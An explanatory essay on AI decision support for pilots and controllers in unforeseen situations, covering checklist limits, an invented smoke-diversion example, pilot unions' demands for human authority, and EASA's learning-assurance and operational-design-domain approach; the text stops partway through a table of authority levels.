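# AI Decision Support in Aviation Situations Outside Its Training, and the Role of Human Judgement

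## What makes an aviation situation underspecified

AI decision support in aviation is software that informs or advises a pilot or an air traffic controller, who then makes the decision. It may rank airports for a diversion, flag a conflict between two aircraft, or answer a pilot's question in ordinary language. The software can use rule-based systems, which give responses that people wrote in advance, or learned models, which give responses derived from training on example data. Large language models are learned models trained on very large amounts of text, and they can answer questions and reason in words.

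Most problems in flight have happened before and have written procedures. The debate over AI in cockpits and control rooms is mostly about problems that have no procedure. Pilots' associations want people to make every decision in those cases. Regulators would limit AI to the conditions its designers have declared in advance, known as its operational design domain. Some developers of general-purpose assistants expect their models to handle unfamiliar situations, and some engineers want automation that can finish a flight on its own.

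A situation is underspecified when the available rules, data or goals do not settle what to do. Known faults may combine in a way that the procedures do not cover and the training data does not include. Information may be missing, or two sources may contradict each other. Goals may also conflict, with no rule to rank them, even when the facts are clear. One emergency can involve all of these problems, but it is useful to distinguish them because they need different remedies. For example, a better sensor can supply missing information but cannot resolve a conflict of goals.

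### How a crew handles a fault

Malfunctions are a routine part of airline flying. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) cites audits of normal flights in which malfunctions were a threat to managing the flight path 20% of the time. On a modern airliner, the crew usually learns of a fault from a message on a screen. Boeing's warning display is called EICAS (engine indicating and crew alerting system), and Airbus's is called ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitor). These displays help pilots sort and prioritise alerts, and can show what to do next or which systems still work.

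The message is the cue for a checklist. Boeing's *747 Quick Reference Handbook* (2009), which 747 crews use to look up emergency checklists, has a separate entry for each known fault, such as a dead electrical bus (a line that distributes power), a generator off line, a fuel imbalance or a cargo fire. Some problems, such as a fuel leak at an engine or a damaged window, set off no message, so the pilots must recognise the condition themselves and find the right page.

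The pilots first get the flight path under control, then carry out any memory items, the few critical steps that cannot wait until they find the checklist. The pilot flying then calls for the checklist, and the other pilot reads it aloud, beginning with the title and enough of the description to confirm that they have the right one. In flight, both must agree aloud before either moves a fuel control switch or an engine fire switch. According to Boeing, only a few situations need an immediate response, and crews usually have time to assess before they act.

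Air traffic controllers can move other traffic away and pass on weather and runway information. A captain declares an emergency by saying "Mayday" when in distress, or "Pan-Pan" when the situation is less acute. *Chapter 10. Emergencies*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's standing order to controllers, requires a controller who believes an emergency exists to handle it as one, even if the pilot has used neither word.

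In an emergency that requires immediate action, US law also lets the pilot in command depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but it provides no rules to replace them. A pilot who uses this authority to depart from a clearance must tell air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain an amended one, according to *Chapter 6. Emergency Procedures* in the FAA's manual for pilots.

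### Where written procedures stop

Boeing tells crews that it is "not possible to develop checklists for all conceivable situations". It says that crews may have to combine elements of several checklists after multiple failures, and that the captain may need to deviate from a checklist altogether. Even where a checklist directs an engine shutdown, the captain must judge whether running the engine at reduced thrust would be safer.

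The FAA takes the same approach with controllers. It says it prescribes no specific procedures because of the "infinite variety of possible emergency situations", and it leaves the controller to choose the most appropriate course. In the foreword to an earlier edition of the order, *Air Traffic Control* (1997), the FAA asks controllers to use their best judgement in situations the order does not cover.

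Combinations of alerts are the plainest reason for the gap. An aircraft with 200 distinct alert messages has 19,900 possible pairs of messages and about 1.3 million possible triples. Most of these will never occur, and in many that do, the crew can run one checklist after the other. The difficulty comes when the checklists interact. Boeing writes its checklists on the assumption that the system controls were in their normal positions beforehand, but an earlier fault may have already broken that assumption. A step that deals with one fault can also cause another. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) quotes a pilot who pointed out that running the smoke checklist on the ground switches off a fan that cools the electronics, which causes an equipment overheat.

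Overlaps can also occur inside a single checklist. One example, from a NASA presentation on Boeing's handbook, is a procedure for lost electrical power. The crew reaches the consequences of the fourth listed condition while the second and third also apply, and must then complete a different checklist. Better testing would close some of these gaps, but Chandra and colleagues report that the tight integration of newer avionics makes it harder for manufacturers to test every combination of failures and identify the procedures pilots might need. After a separate NASA analysis of emergency checklists, Burian concluded that no perfect checklist exists or is likely to.

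Missing or contradictory information causes problems earlier, because the crew cannot tell which checklist to open. One failed airspeed or angle-of-attack sensor may feed several systems and set off a cascade of unpredictable indications. Smoke is a common case, and the FAA told airlines in *Design and Content of Checklists for In-Flight Smoke, Fire and Fumes* (2008) that the evidence in such events is often inconclusive or ambiguous. An odd smell and a small cloud that quickly disappears may come from a fire or from normal air conditioning. Detectors do not necessarily help. Burian and colleagues cite a study in which false cargo smoke alarms outnumbered real ones by 200 to 1 between 1994 and 1999.

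When goals conflict, more data may not help. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, built two mock-ups of a diversion aid that compared airports on flight time, runway length, braking action, landing-distance margin, weather, distance to a hospital and about a dozen other criteria. One of the mock-ups also ranked the airports. The system could suggest criteria and acceptable values for a given emergency, but the pilot had to put the criteria in order of importance before it could produce a ranking. Commercial goals can also affect the decision. Burian and colleagues note that cost can make crews reluctant to divert, or draw them to an airport with maintenance facilities when another is closer.

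### Rules, patterns and understanding

A person or a machine can decide by following a written rule, matching the case to a pattern from earlier cases, or reasoning from an understanding of how the aircraft works. Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) gives the standard account of how people move between such methods.

Rasmussen distinguishes three levels of performance. At the skill level a person acts smoothly and without conscious attention, as an experienced pilot does when holding an aircraft level by hand. At the rule level the person recognises a familiar state and applies a stored procedure, learned from experience, instruction or a book. At the knowledge level no rule is available, so the person has to state the goal explicitly, think of possible plans, and test them against a mental model of how the system works.

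The same instrument can serve all three levels, as in Rasmussen's example of a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. An operator who makes continuous small corrections to keep the needle on a set point is using the reading as a "signal". If the valve is closed but the needle still shows flow, the operator's stored rule is to recalibrate the meter, and the reading is a "sign", a cue for a known action. If the needle still shows flow after recalibration, the operator must work out what in the pipework could cause the reading, perhaps a leak. Rasmussen calls the reading a "symbol" here, meaning information a person can reason with.

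Moving up to the knowledge level is hard, partly because people keep looking for a rule. Rasmussen quotes operators from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who told Congress that they had been weighing several procedures to find the proper one, which nobody had written. One operator said he had interpreted a gauge in light of the emergency procedure, which was based on the kinds of accident the designers had anticipated.

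Rasmussen's levels describe people, so applying them to software is only an analogy. Rule-based software fits the rule level fairly well. A learned model is harder to place because it matches patterns, much as an experienced pilot recognises a state, but nobody can read its rules like a checklist. Large language models are even harder to place, since they learn patterns from text and can also work through an unfamiliar problem in words. The four camps disagree partly about how far this amounts to knowledge-based reasoning about an aircraft in trouble.

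### How each method fails on a new case

Rule-based software has no response when none of its conditions match. A false match, in which the software applies a sound rule to a situation that does not exist, is more dangerous. In 1996, a blocked air-pressure probe gave a false airspeed to a Boeing 757's autopilot, which pitched the nose up by 18 degrees. An advantage of rules is that an engineer can read them and may spot a gap before it causes a failure.

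A learned model will usually produce an answer whatever the input, so its failures are harder to notice. Its test score estimates how often it is right on cases from the same distribution as its training data, where a distribution means the possible cases and how often each occurs. A score of 99% on fresh data from the training distribution is evidence about performance in service only to the extent that the cases in service follow a similar distribution. If a case is unlike the training data, it lies outside the training distribution and the 99% no longer applies. The model may still be right on such cases, but nobody has measured how often.

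In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that a model generalises if it performs well on unseen data, by which it means new data from the same distribution as the training set. The agency also distinguishes two kinds of case that fall outside a model's design conditions. An "outlier" is outside the declared range of at least one listed parameter, such as an air temperature below the stated minimum, and software can check for it. A "novelty" passes every check on the list but differs in some respect that nobody thought to include. For example, the designers of a landing camera might specify daylight, visibility and runway width, and the aircraft might then arrive, with all three in range, at a runway half covered in volcanic ash. A combination of faults can also pass these checks when each reading is within its familiar range but the readings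 have never occurred together.

People can at least ask whether two odd faults have one cause, but they are not especially good at it under pressure. Rasmussen points out that a person can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they work through interconnected causes as a series of simple steps and tend not to go back and develop an alternative. Stress makes this worse by narrowing attention and reducing working memory, according to research reviewed by Burian and colleagues. A pilot may fix on one indicator, or struggle to work out the landing distance on a wet runway with reduced flaps. Stress impairs well-practised control of the aircraft much less.

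People also make errors at the rule level. Johnson, in the lecture *Rasmussen: Skill, Rules and Knowledge*, lists the typical ones as misclassifying the situation and applying the wrong rule, while errors at the knowledge level typically involve incomplete or incorrect knowledge. This matters for what a decision aid should display. Vicente and Rasmussen argue in *Ecological Interface Design* that an interface should support all three levels (skill, rule and knowledge) without forcing the operator to work at a higher level than the task requires.

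### Rare events and new events

A procedure or model may be able to deal with a situation even if it hardly ever happens. An engine failure is rare in any one pilot's career, but crews have a good checklist for it and practise it in simulators. In one of the reports that Burian and colleagues reviewed, a pilot who had just shut down an engine for the first time in 20 years of flying wrote that it felt like the thousandth. A smell of unknown origin is much less unusual, yet may leave a crew with no clear rule to follow.

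The same review suggests how much coverage matters. Burian and colleagues examined 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations from a US confidential reporting system. They classed 22 as "textbook" cases, which generally meant a single malfunction with a good checklist and plenty of simulator practice, and judged that crews had handled 19 of them well. Only 6 of the other 85 went well. However, pilots file these reports voluntarily and mostly when something has gone badly, so the figures don't measure how often crews succeed in general. They also don't isolate the pilots' judgement, because a case also counted as a problem if the checklist or other material was at fault.

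A rare case may lie well inside a learned model's training distribution, especially if developers have added simulated examples, but the model can still handle it badly. If engine failures make up 1% of the test cases, a model can get every one of them wrong and still score 99% overall. Engineers can find that weakness by testing the rare cases separately, but they cannot test a case that nobody has thought of.

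A new feature makes a situation underspecified only when it changes, or might change, what the crew should do. Every flight has some combination of load, wind and traffic that has never occurred before, but this rarely affects the crew's decisions.

### An invented example: smoke and two runways

In this invented case, a twin-engine airliner is cruising at night when the pilots and cabin crew smell smoke. Nobody can find a source, and no detector has gone off. Within a few minutes, the warning display shows that one electrical bus has lost power. A second message, for an anti-skid braking fault, comes and goes, and one cockpit screen flickers. Each message has its own checklist, but no checklist fits all the symptoms.

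Two airports are within reach. One is 18 minutes away and has a wet runway of 1,900 metres. The other is 45 minutes away and has a dry runway of 3,500 metres. On the wet runway, the aircraft needs 1,650 metres to stop if the anti-skid works and 2,400 metres if it does not.

Much of this is already settled. According to SKYbrary's *Checklists and Procedures for Non-Alerted Fire/Smoke/Fume Events* (2026), the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, brought together manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations in 2004 to improve the checklists for smoke that has not set off a detector. The result was AeroSafety World's 18-step *Template for Un-alerted Smoke Fire and Fumes* (2016), first issued in 2005. The crew puts on oxygen masks and goggles if required, establishes communication with the cabin, and carries out the manufacturer's initial steps against the most likely sources.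 *Flight Crew Response to In-Flight Smoke, Fire, or Fumes* (McKenzie, 2009) explains that these steps should be quick, simple and reversible, and require no analysis by the crew.

If nobody can see and quickly extinguish a source, the crew takes any remaining essential steps and then, at step 10, starts a diversion to the nearest suitable airport. It continues the checklist during the diversion, working through one aircraft system after another. The crew in the example therefore does not have to debate whether to continue to its destination. Under McKenzie's account of the template, it could do so only if it had positively identified the source, confirmed that it was out, and seen the smoke or fumes clearing.

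The template uses "consider" instead of a direct instruction for three actions: reversing the initial steps once the source is out, landing immediately if the situation becomes unmanageable, and landing immediately if the smoke persists after every system step. McKenzie also states that the template does not address multiple events, which the electrical faults may be.

| Part of the decision | What exists in writing | What stays open |
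|---|---|---|
| Masks and communication | Fixed early steps | Whether the crew needs masks and goggles |
| First attempts to remove the source | Manufacturer's initial steps | Very little |
| Whether to divert | Divert unless the source is known and out, and the smoke is clearing | Very little |
| Electrical faults | One checklist for each message | Which to run first, and whether they interfere |
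| Whether the near airport is "suitable" | Stopping distances with and without anti-skid | Which distance applies |
| Risk of fire against risk of an overrun | A preference for the nearest suitable airport | How much overrun risk 27 minutes is worth |
| When the smoke is "unmanageable" | A warning to consider an immediate landing | The threshold |

The main difficulty is choosing the runway. Let *f* be the chance that a fire gets out of control during the extra 27 minutes, *o* the extra chance of running off the end of the short runway, and *F* and *O* how bad each outcome would be. The near airport is the better choice when *f* × *F* is greater than *o* × *O*. If an uncontrolled fire in the air is 50 times as bad as an overrun, and the extra chance of an overrun is 20%, the near airport is the better choice if the chance of such a fire exceeds 0.4%.

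That partly explains why the industry tends to favour landing soon. But the crew does not know *f*, which depends on a source it has not found, and can only guess at *o*, which depends on the brakes. The factor of 50 is a value judgement that no instrument supplies.

Rule-based software might treat the anti-skid message as correct, find that 2,400 metres exceeds 1,900, and rule out the near airport. That rule is sensible for an aircraft with only a brake fault. A learned model would rank the two airports based on past diversions, perhaps with high confidence, whether or not any of them had involved this combination of symptoms.

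A captain might suspect that one overheating component is causing the smell, the dead bus and the brake fault, in which case time is short and the near runway looks better. The crew could test this by cutting power to the component and waiting to see whether the smell fades. But if the captain is right, cutting the power may also turn a possible loss of anti-skid into a certain one.

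## Why pilots' associations want people to make every decision

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents professional pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents them worldwide. Their common position on AI is in ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper of December 2025. They accept that AI could help pilots make use of large amounts of data, but they want a person to make every decision. Their argument has four premises:

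1. Situations that nobody foresaw will keep occurring in flight.
2. People can perceive what is happening in such a situation, anticipate what comes next, and improvise.
3. An AI system at the limits of its design may stop responding, or may invent an answer without warning the pilot.
4. Whoever is accountable for the outcome needs a matching degree of control.

Pilots' associations conclude that an AI system should only present options, never one fixed outcome. It should show how it selected the options and its level of confidence in them. The pilot then picks one, or none, and starts any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output.

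ECA took a harder line when commenting on the AI rules that EASA proposed in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that ECA said people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that might give AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. The warning applies to "the current level of technological maturity", so better technology could in principle remove the objection. Other statements make claims that test results could not overturn. In a joint statement quoted in FLYING's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say*, ECA, IFALPA and the US-based Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) said that technology, however sophisticated, "is not a replacement for pilots on the flight deck".

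### From unforeseen situations to every decision

Hardly anyone disputes that unforeseen situations will keep occurring, and Boeing and the FAA say that their own procedures can't anticipate every situation. But most decisions in flight are routine, and it is not obvious why a person should have to make those too.

One reason is that nobody can reliably separate unforeseen cases from routine ones in advance. The smoke emergency described above began with a smell, which usually has a harmless cause. A system with authority over routine events would have been in charge when the emergency started, and would have had to detect that the event was no longer routine.

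Pilots' associations also want people to make every decision so that pilots stay in practice. In its August 2025 concept paper, *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) warns that pilots may lose the hands-on skills they need in emergencies as automation takes over routine work, and that depending too much on automation also erodes their decision-making.

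Both reasons are practical, and they might weaken if systems learned to hand over reliably and pilots practised more in simulators. The claim that people should make *every* decision therefore depends mostly on accountability.

### Creativity, perception and a personal stake

ECA and IFALPA emphasize creativity and intuition. They write that an experienced pilot can find solutions "outside the logical decision trees of AI systems". This fairly describes the limits of rule-based software, but a large language model does not follow a decision tree, and recent models have solved problems that had defeated human experts. The associations cite no studies showing that pilots improvise better than such models.

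Jack Netskar, then IFALPA's president, made a similar claim in 2023: "AI doesn't have context, AI doesn't have experience" (Claims Journal, 2023). The point about experience is debatable, since a model could learn from the records of far more flights than any pilot will make. The point about context seems stronger, at least for now.

Pilots can smell smoke, feel a vibration and hear how worried the cabin crew sound. The associations add that people are better at knowing "what to look for". In the smoke example, software that read only the aircraft's data would have had no sign of a possible fire. This advantage could shrink, because engineers can add sensors and a pilot can tell the system about the smell. Human senses can also mislead, as when a pilot flying in cloud cannot reliably feel whether the aircraft is banking. Direct perception is a good reason to keep people involved as a source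 of information, but it does not settle who should make the final choice.

A pilot on board also has a personal stake, because he or she faces the same danger as the passengers. This matters most when goals conflict. If software contains a figure for how much worse a fire is than an overrun, an engineer or an airline chose it long before the flight, perhaps with costs in mind. ECA calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, whose job includes resisting commercial pressure.

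Having their own lives at stake gives pilots a reason to decide well, but it doesn't give them the skill to do so. It also can't be the whole basis of the associations' position, since they want air traffic controllers, who are safely on the ground, to be able to challenge and adjust AI outputs too. Pilots are also still subject to pressure. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports the results of ECA's survey of 7,200 European pilots in August and September 2026. It found that 69.1% worried about negative consequences if they refused to extend a duty period, and 24.2% said they fly without reporting it when they are fatigued or unfit. In the previous four weeks, 76.8% had had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft. ECA reasonably uses these figures to argue for better protection against fatigue, but they also weaken any argument that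 assumes pilots are alert and independent.

The remaining argument is about responsibility. When goals conflict, there may be no correct answer for a pilot or a model to find, but it still matters who has the right to choose and who is responsible for the choice. A captain can have that right without being more capable than the software. This seems to be the associations' strongest argument, because a better model would not by itself undermine it.

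### Accountability and control

ECA and IFALPA argue that as long as the law holds pilots, controllers and maintenance staff accountable for decisions made with AI, these people need matching control, understanding and authority. For the legal basis, the concept paper cites the international rules of the air, which make the pilot in command the final authority, and a European rule on emergencies similar to the US one.

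The underlying principle is that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not influence. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, and describes cases in which a person is blamed despite having little control over what the automation did. ECA's example of automation that sidelined pilots is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which ECA says pilots also lacked adequate information. The problem is older than AI, since the automation in those accidents was not a learned model.

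The argument that accountable pilots need control applies only if pilots are accountable, and a legislature could instead make the manufacturer or airline accountable for what the system decides. The associations object that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and pilots may then try to shift the blame instead of looking for the best outcome. For example, a captain who favours the near runway might accept the system's choice of the far one to avoid being blamed for overriding it.

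This is plausible, but a list of options would not remove the temptation. The associations also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the system showed. A captain who rejected the top option and then ran off the runway would have to explain that recorded decision. ECA already worries that fear of litigation may stop pilots from taking necessary action in ambiguous situations. If so, pilots would need both the right to reject advice and legal protection when they do so in good faith.

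Pilots must also have real control over the decision. A pilot who has ten seconds to choose and no way to check the options has only formal authority, which is the position Elish describes. The associations' demand for "understanding" therefore matters as much as their demand for an override.

### Silence, invention and confidence levels

ECA and IFALPA describe two ways an AI system may fail at the edge of its operational design domain, and each needs a different remedy. A system that stops responding at least does not mislead anyone. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a report on an industry forum that dealt mainly with safety management, recommends that a system with too little confidence output "I don't know" and refer the case to a person. The crew then loses the system's help just when their workload is likely to be high.

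An invented answer is worse because nothing marks it as invented. The associations propose showing a confidence level with the options, but a system that invents an answer without warning may attach high confidence to it. Confidence levels, like test scores, are least reliable in unforeseen situations, which are the main reason for wanting a human to decide. The pilot's right to reject every option is still a safeguard, but the pilot would have to recognize the need to use it without help from the display.

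It is also unclear what the system's confidence is supposed to measure, because the better choice depends on a value judgement as well as the facts. In the smoke example, if a fire is considered 50 times as bad as an overrun, the near airport is better when the chance of an uncontrolled fire exceeds 0.4%. If a fire is considered only 20 times as bad, that threshold rises to 1%. If the system estimates the chance at 0.6%, the near airport is therefore better under the first weighting and the far airport under the second. A label such as "far airport, 80% confidence" would hide this value judgement, whereas displaying the two risks and the point at which the ranking flips would leave it to the captain.

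### Whether a list of options steers the choice

Whoever designs a list has already decided which options to leave out and which to put first. Suppose the software drops the near airport because of the anti-skid message and offers three distant ones instead. The software has presented options rather than a fixed outcome, and the pilot can choose freely among them, but a captain who suspects a spreading fire will not find the near runway on the list.

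Developers are already building tools of this kind. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a tool from Kairós Aeroespacial that was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026. FOR-DEC is a decision method taught to airline crews, whose letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The software helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, which covers much of the first three steps. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker, which is true of the fourth step, but a captain who takes the facts, options and risks from software has less left to decide.

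The associations partly anticipate this when they ask that the system show how it selected its options. To meet that demand, a display would have to show the near airport as excluded and explain why, so that the captain could put it back on the list. The Flight Safety Foundation's forum report recommends that users be able to modify a recommendation as well as accept or reject it. An airline could also have the captain name a preferred airport before the software shows its own list.

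Choosing takes time, however, and pilots do not always get a choice. When two aircraft are about to collide, existing equipment gives each crew a single instruction, which the pilots must follow.

### What a ban on black boxes would exclude

ECA and IFALPA consider "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. They mean systems whose inputs, processing and decision-making people cannot understand or trace. Which systems this would exclude depends on what counts as tracing.

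On a strict reading, an engineer must be able to follow the processing and explain why it led to the output. No large learned model meets that requirement today, so the ban would exclude all large language models. It would probably also exclude some more modest systems, such as software that spots aircraft in camera images, which typically uses a learned model whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reports that the first applications might be runway overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection.

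On a loose reading, the requirement is met if investigators can reconstruct what the system received and what it displayed. A large model could meet it if the operator stored the inputs, outputs and model version. However, these records are useful after an accident and do not help a pilot make a decision during the flight.

A more useful test may be whether the pilot can check the output, even if nobody can follow the processing. A pilot can often check a traffic warning by looking out of the window, or a landing distance by consulting a table. A suggestion that a smell, a dead electrical bus and a brake fault have one cause is much harder to check in time. EASA's approach is closer to this test than to a ban. In its comments to Halldale, the agency treats explainability as a way for operators to understand a system's limits and intervene safely. Its requirements depend on how much authority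 the system has and how it affects safety.

The associations also praise intuition, which pilots cannot always explain either. They could reply that an investigator can question a pilot and a regulator can withdraw a licence. That is a fair answer, but it relies on accountability rather than transparency.

### The associations' interest in crew numbers

Pilots' associations have an interest in how many pilots an airline employs. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot would be alone at the controls for part of a flight, typically while the other rests during the cruise. ALPA told its members in *Air Line Pilot* (2025) that it and ECA had got EASA to back down from fast-tracking rules for reduced crews. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign. An ITF director says in *Aviation workers unite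 to keep two pilots on every flight* that AI must support a two-pilot crew and not replace it. ITF's campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, calls reduced crewing the leading edge of "automation-driven de-staffing". The joint position paper also asks for collective compensation when others profit from systems built on pilots' flight data.

The pilots' associations' interest in the outcome doesn't make their premises false. Whether an AI system invents answers doesn't depend on who complains about it. Airlines have money at stake too, so if an interest were enough to refute an argument, it would also refute theirs. Diario Libre's *El empuje por automatizar los aviones para eliminar las posiciones de pilotos* (2026), an opinion article, puts pilots at up to 10% of an airline's costs and estimates that cutting pilot positions could save long-haul carriers 2–3% of their operating costs.

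The associations' interest affects how far to take them at their word. Readers can assess the argument from accountability without trusting the associations, but the joint paper offers no data for the claim that pilots are better at improvising, so that claim rests on the associations' authority. The same caution applies to the ITF's campaign film, which collects moments when a second pilot made the difference between a safe landing and disaster. These cases are evidence that a second pilot can help, but they can't show how often, because nobody was collecting the flights on which the second pilot made things worse.

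The case for two pilots also rests on separate arguments. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, which the federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted to the UN's aviation body in August 2025, relies on cross-checking between pilots, fatigue, and the danger that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated. It also cites EASA's finding of May 2025 that nobody can currently show that extended minimum crew operations are as safe as normal ones. These arguments concern how many people should be in the cockpit. A single pilot who chose every option and could override every system would satisfy the paper's rules on AI. Adding a second pilot would not satisfy them if both had to follow a computer's orders.

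## Why regulators confine AI to declared conditions

Aviation regulators start from what a developer can prove about a system, whereas pilots' associations start from who should make a decision. Regulators hold that an AI system can be approved if its developer declares the conditions in which it will work, shows that it works well enough in them, and arranges for a person or another system to take over outside them. A test score is evidence only about cases like those tested, so the declaration states in advance which conditions the score covers. EASA's standard is that an AI component should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional one.

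### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Airliners already depend on software, and regulators accept it without estimating how often it will fail. Code does not break at random as hardware does, so regulators look at how carefully the developer wrote and checked it. Engineers divide the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system, and then for each item in the system, and trace the code back to them. Suppose an item must warn the crew when a fuel tank falls below 600 kilograms. A few lines of code compare the amount of fuel with that limit, engineers test them at 599 and 601 kilograms, and a reviewer can see that the lines do nothing else.

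A developer can require a large learned model to find the runway in a camera image, but cannot write a requirement for each of the thousands or millions of numerical weights that training produces. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 describes the links between the levels of requirements as broken. The designer can't derive the lower-level requirements from the higher-level ones, or show that the lower-level requirements together cover the higher-level ones. Failure analysis also suffers, because engineers normally list the ways each item can go wrong, and the FAA warns that they may not even be able to identify a model's anomalous behaviour.

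The FAA treats a trained model as a mathematical function. Engineers can still check in the usual way that a computer calculates that function correctly, but they can't show by tracing that training has produced the right function.

### Declaring the domain

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, in which the developer shows that the data were suitable, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the finished model performs well on new data from the declared conditions.

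The developer declares the operating conditions once for the whole system, as the operational domain, and again in more detail for the AI component inside it, as the operational design domain. The operational design domain may include parameters that matter only to the component, such as the blur in a camera image. Its ranges are usually the same as those of the operational domain or narrower, although EASA allows a few to be wider if the extra data improve the model.

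The table below shows an operational design domain for an invented diversion adviser, in which a learned model ranks airports. The figures are illustrative.

| Parameter | Widest range | Tighter range in some conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time to the airport | 0–120 minutes | 0–60 minutes with an engine shut down |
| Runway length | 1,600–4,500 m | At least 1,800 m if wet, or 2,600 m if wet with an anti-skid fault |
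| Runway surface | Dry or wet | None |
| Crosswind | 0–33 knots | 0–25 knots if the runway is wet |
| Landing weight | 50–66 tonnes | Up to 60 tonnes on runways under 2,000 m |
| Active faults | None, or one from a list of 60 | None |
| Age of the weather report | 0–60 minutes | 0–30 minutes if the crosswind is above 20 knots |

The last column lists dependencies between parameters, which EASA expects a domain to include. Without it, a 66-tonne aircraft landing on a wet 1,600-metre runway in a 33-knot crosswind would pass every check, and the developer would have promised good advice for a landing that nobody should attempt. Tightening every range to suit the worst case would avoid this, but it would make the adviser unusable on many ordinary days.

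The operational domain of the whole system might also include snow-covered runways, where conventional software could take over from the model and list the landing distance at each airport without ranking the airports. EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its function outside the operational domain. The system must then alert the crew, who need a procedure for carrying on without it.

In the smoke emergency described earlier, the crew at first notices only a smell. The table has no line for smoke, so every check passes and the adviser ranks the airports as if nothing were wrong. When the electrical bus fails, there is only one active fault, so the case is still inside the domain. The anti-skid message then adds a second fault, which puts the case outside the domain. But that message comes and goes, so the adviser might withdraw its ranking, restore it and withdraw it again within a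 minute.

The designers could fix this by treating a fault as active for the rest of the flight once it has appeared. The crew would then lose the ranking just as the choice of runway became difficult.

### Data and learning assurance

The developer next collects data to match the domain. EASA wants the data to be complete, with examples from every part of the domain, and representative, with cases distributed as they will be in service. These aims conflict because a data set that matches normal service will contain hardly any engine failures.

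Developers can check completeness by splitting each parameter into bands and counting the examples in each combination. With two kinds of runway surface and five bands for each of the other six parameters, the table yields 31,250 combinations. An airline's records of real diversions would probably leave most of them empty. EASA lets developers fill gaps with simulated cases, but prefers real data for the final test where possible. It also acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

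The developer divides the data into three sets: one to train the model, one to compare versions during development, and one for the final test. In safety-related applications, the test set may not share a single data point with the other two. The developer then has to estimate how much worse the model could do in service than in development. EASA calls this difference the generalisation gap, *G*, and asks for a statement of the form

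P(*G* < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*

Here *ε* is the largest gap the developer will tolerate and *δ* is the accepted chance that the data were unlucky and the limit does not hold. One bound from statistical learning theory, which EASA gives as an example, is

*G* < √{[*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *n*}

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how flexible the family of models is. Flexible models can fit accidents in the data, so a larger *d* loosens the bound. If *d* is one million, *n* is ten million and *δ* is 5%, the bound is about 0.55. A model with a 1% error rate in training could then, as far as the bound can guarantee, be wrong more than half the time in service.

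EASA acknowledges that error bounds based on a model's complexity are often too loose for large neural networks. A large test set can give a much more useful bound that does not depend on complexity. If the adviser makes no serious error in 30,000 independent test cases, its true rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But this rate is an average over cases from the same distribution as the test set, so the adviser could still perform poorly in conditions that are rare within the domain.

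For this reason, EASA asks developers to look for regions where errors cluster, and then to narrow the domain or change the system. They must also check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output. They must test the model on difficult cases, including some from outside the domain and some built to mislead it. Performance checks must cover every pair of domain parameters, which means 21 pairs for the adviser. These checks could still miss a weakness that appears only with a particular combination of three parameter values, if the test data include few such cases.

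The developer freezes the model before it enters service. EASA's 2024 guidance excludes systems that keep learning in service, because each change would undermine the evidence for the approved version.

EASA's scheme sets out what developers should show, but not always how to show it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework*, a 2026 paper on the scheme, finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into learning assurance. Two developers could therefore define different domains for the same adviser and both believe they had met the objectives.

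### Monitoring in service

In flight, the system has to check that its inputs stay inside the design domain, its outputs stay within performance limits, and its confidence stays high enough. EASA notes that checking the inputs can be fairly simple for a table of numbers and much harder for images or language.

A slower form of monitoring happens on the ground. Before the system enters service, the developer decides what to measure, which values should raise concern and how often to review them. Recorded data can then reveal drift, where conditions in service move away from those in the training data. The diversion adviser might encounter drift if the airline began flying to mountain airports, even if every runway there was within the declared lengths. The developer could then extend the domain and retrain the model, but would need new evidence for the new version.

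### Levels of authority

EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority they have. In 2024 it described three levels, each with two parts. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels, starting with Level 0, for systems that do not interact directly with the user and have no link to a decision. The examples in the last column apply the levels to diversions.

| Level | What the system does | What the person can do | Example |
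|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not interact with it directly | Sorts records of past diversions |
| 1A | Helps the user gather and analyse information | Makes every decision | Displays weather and runway data |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Makes every decision | Ranks the airports |
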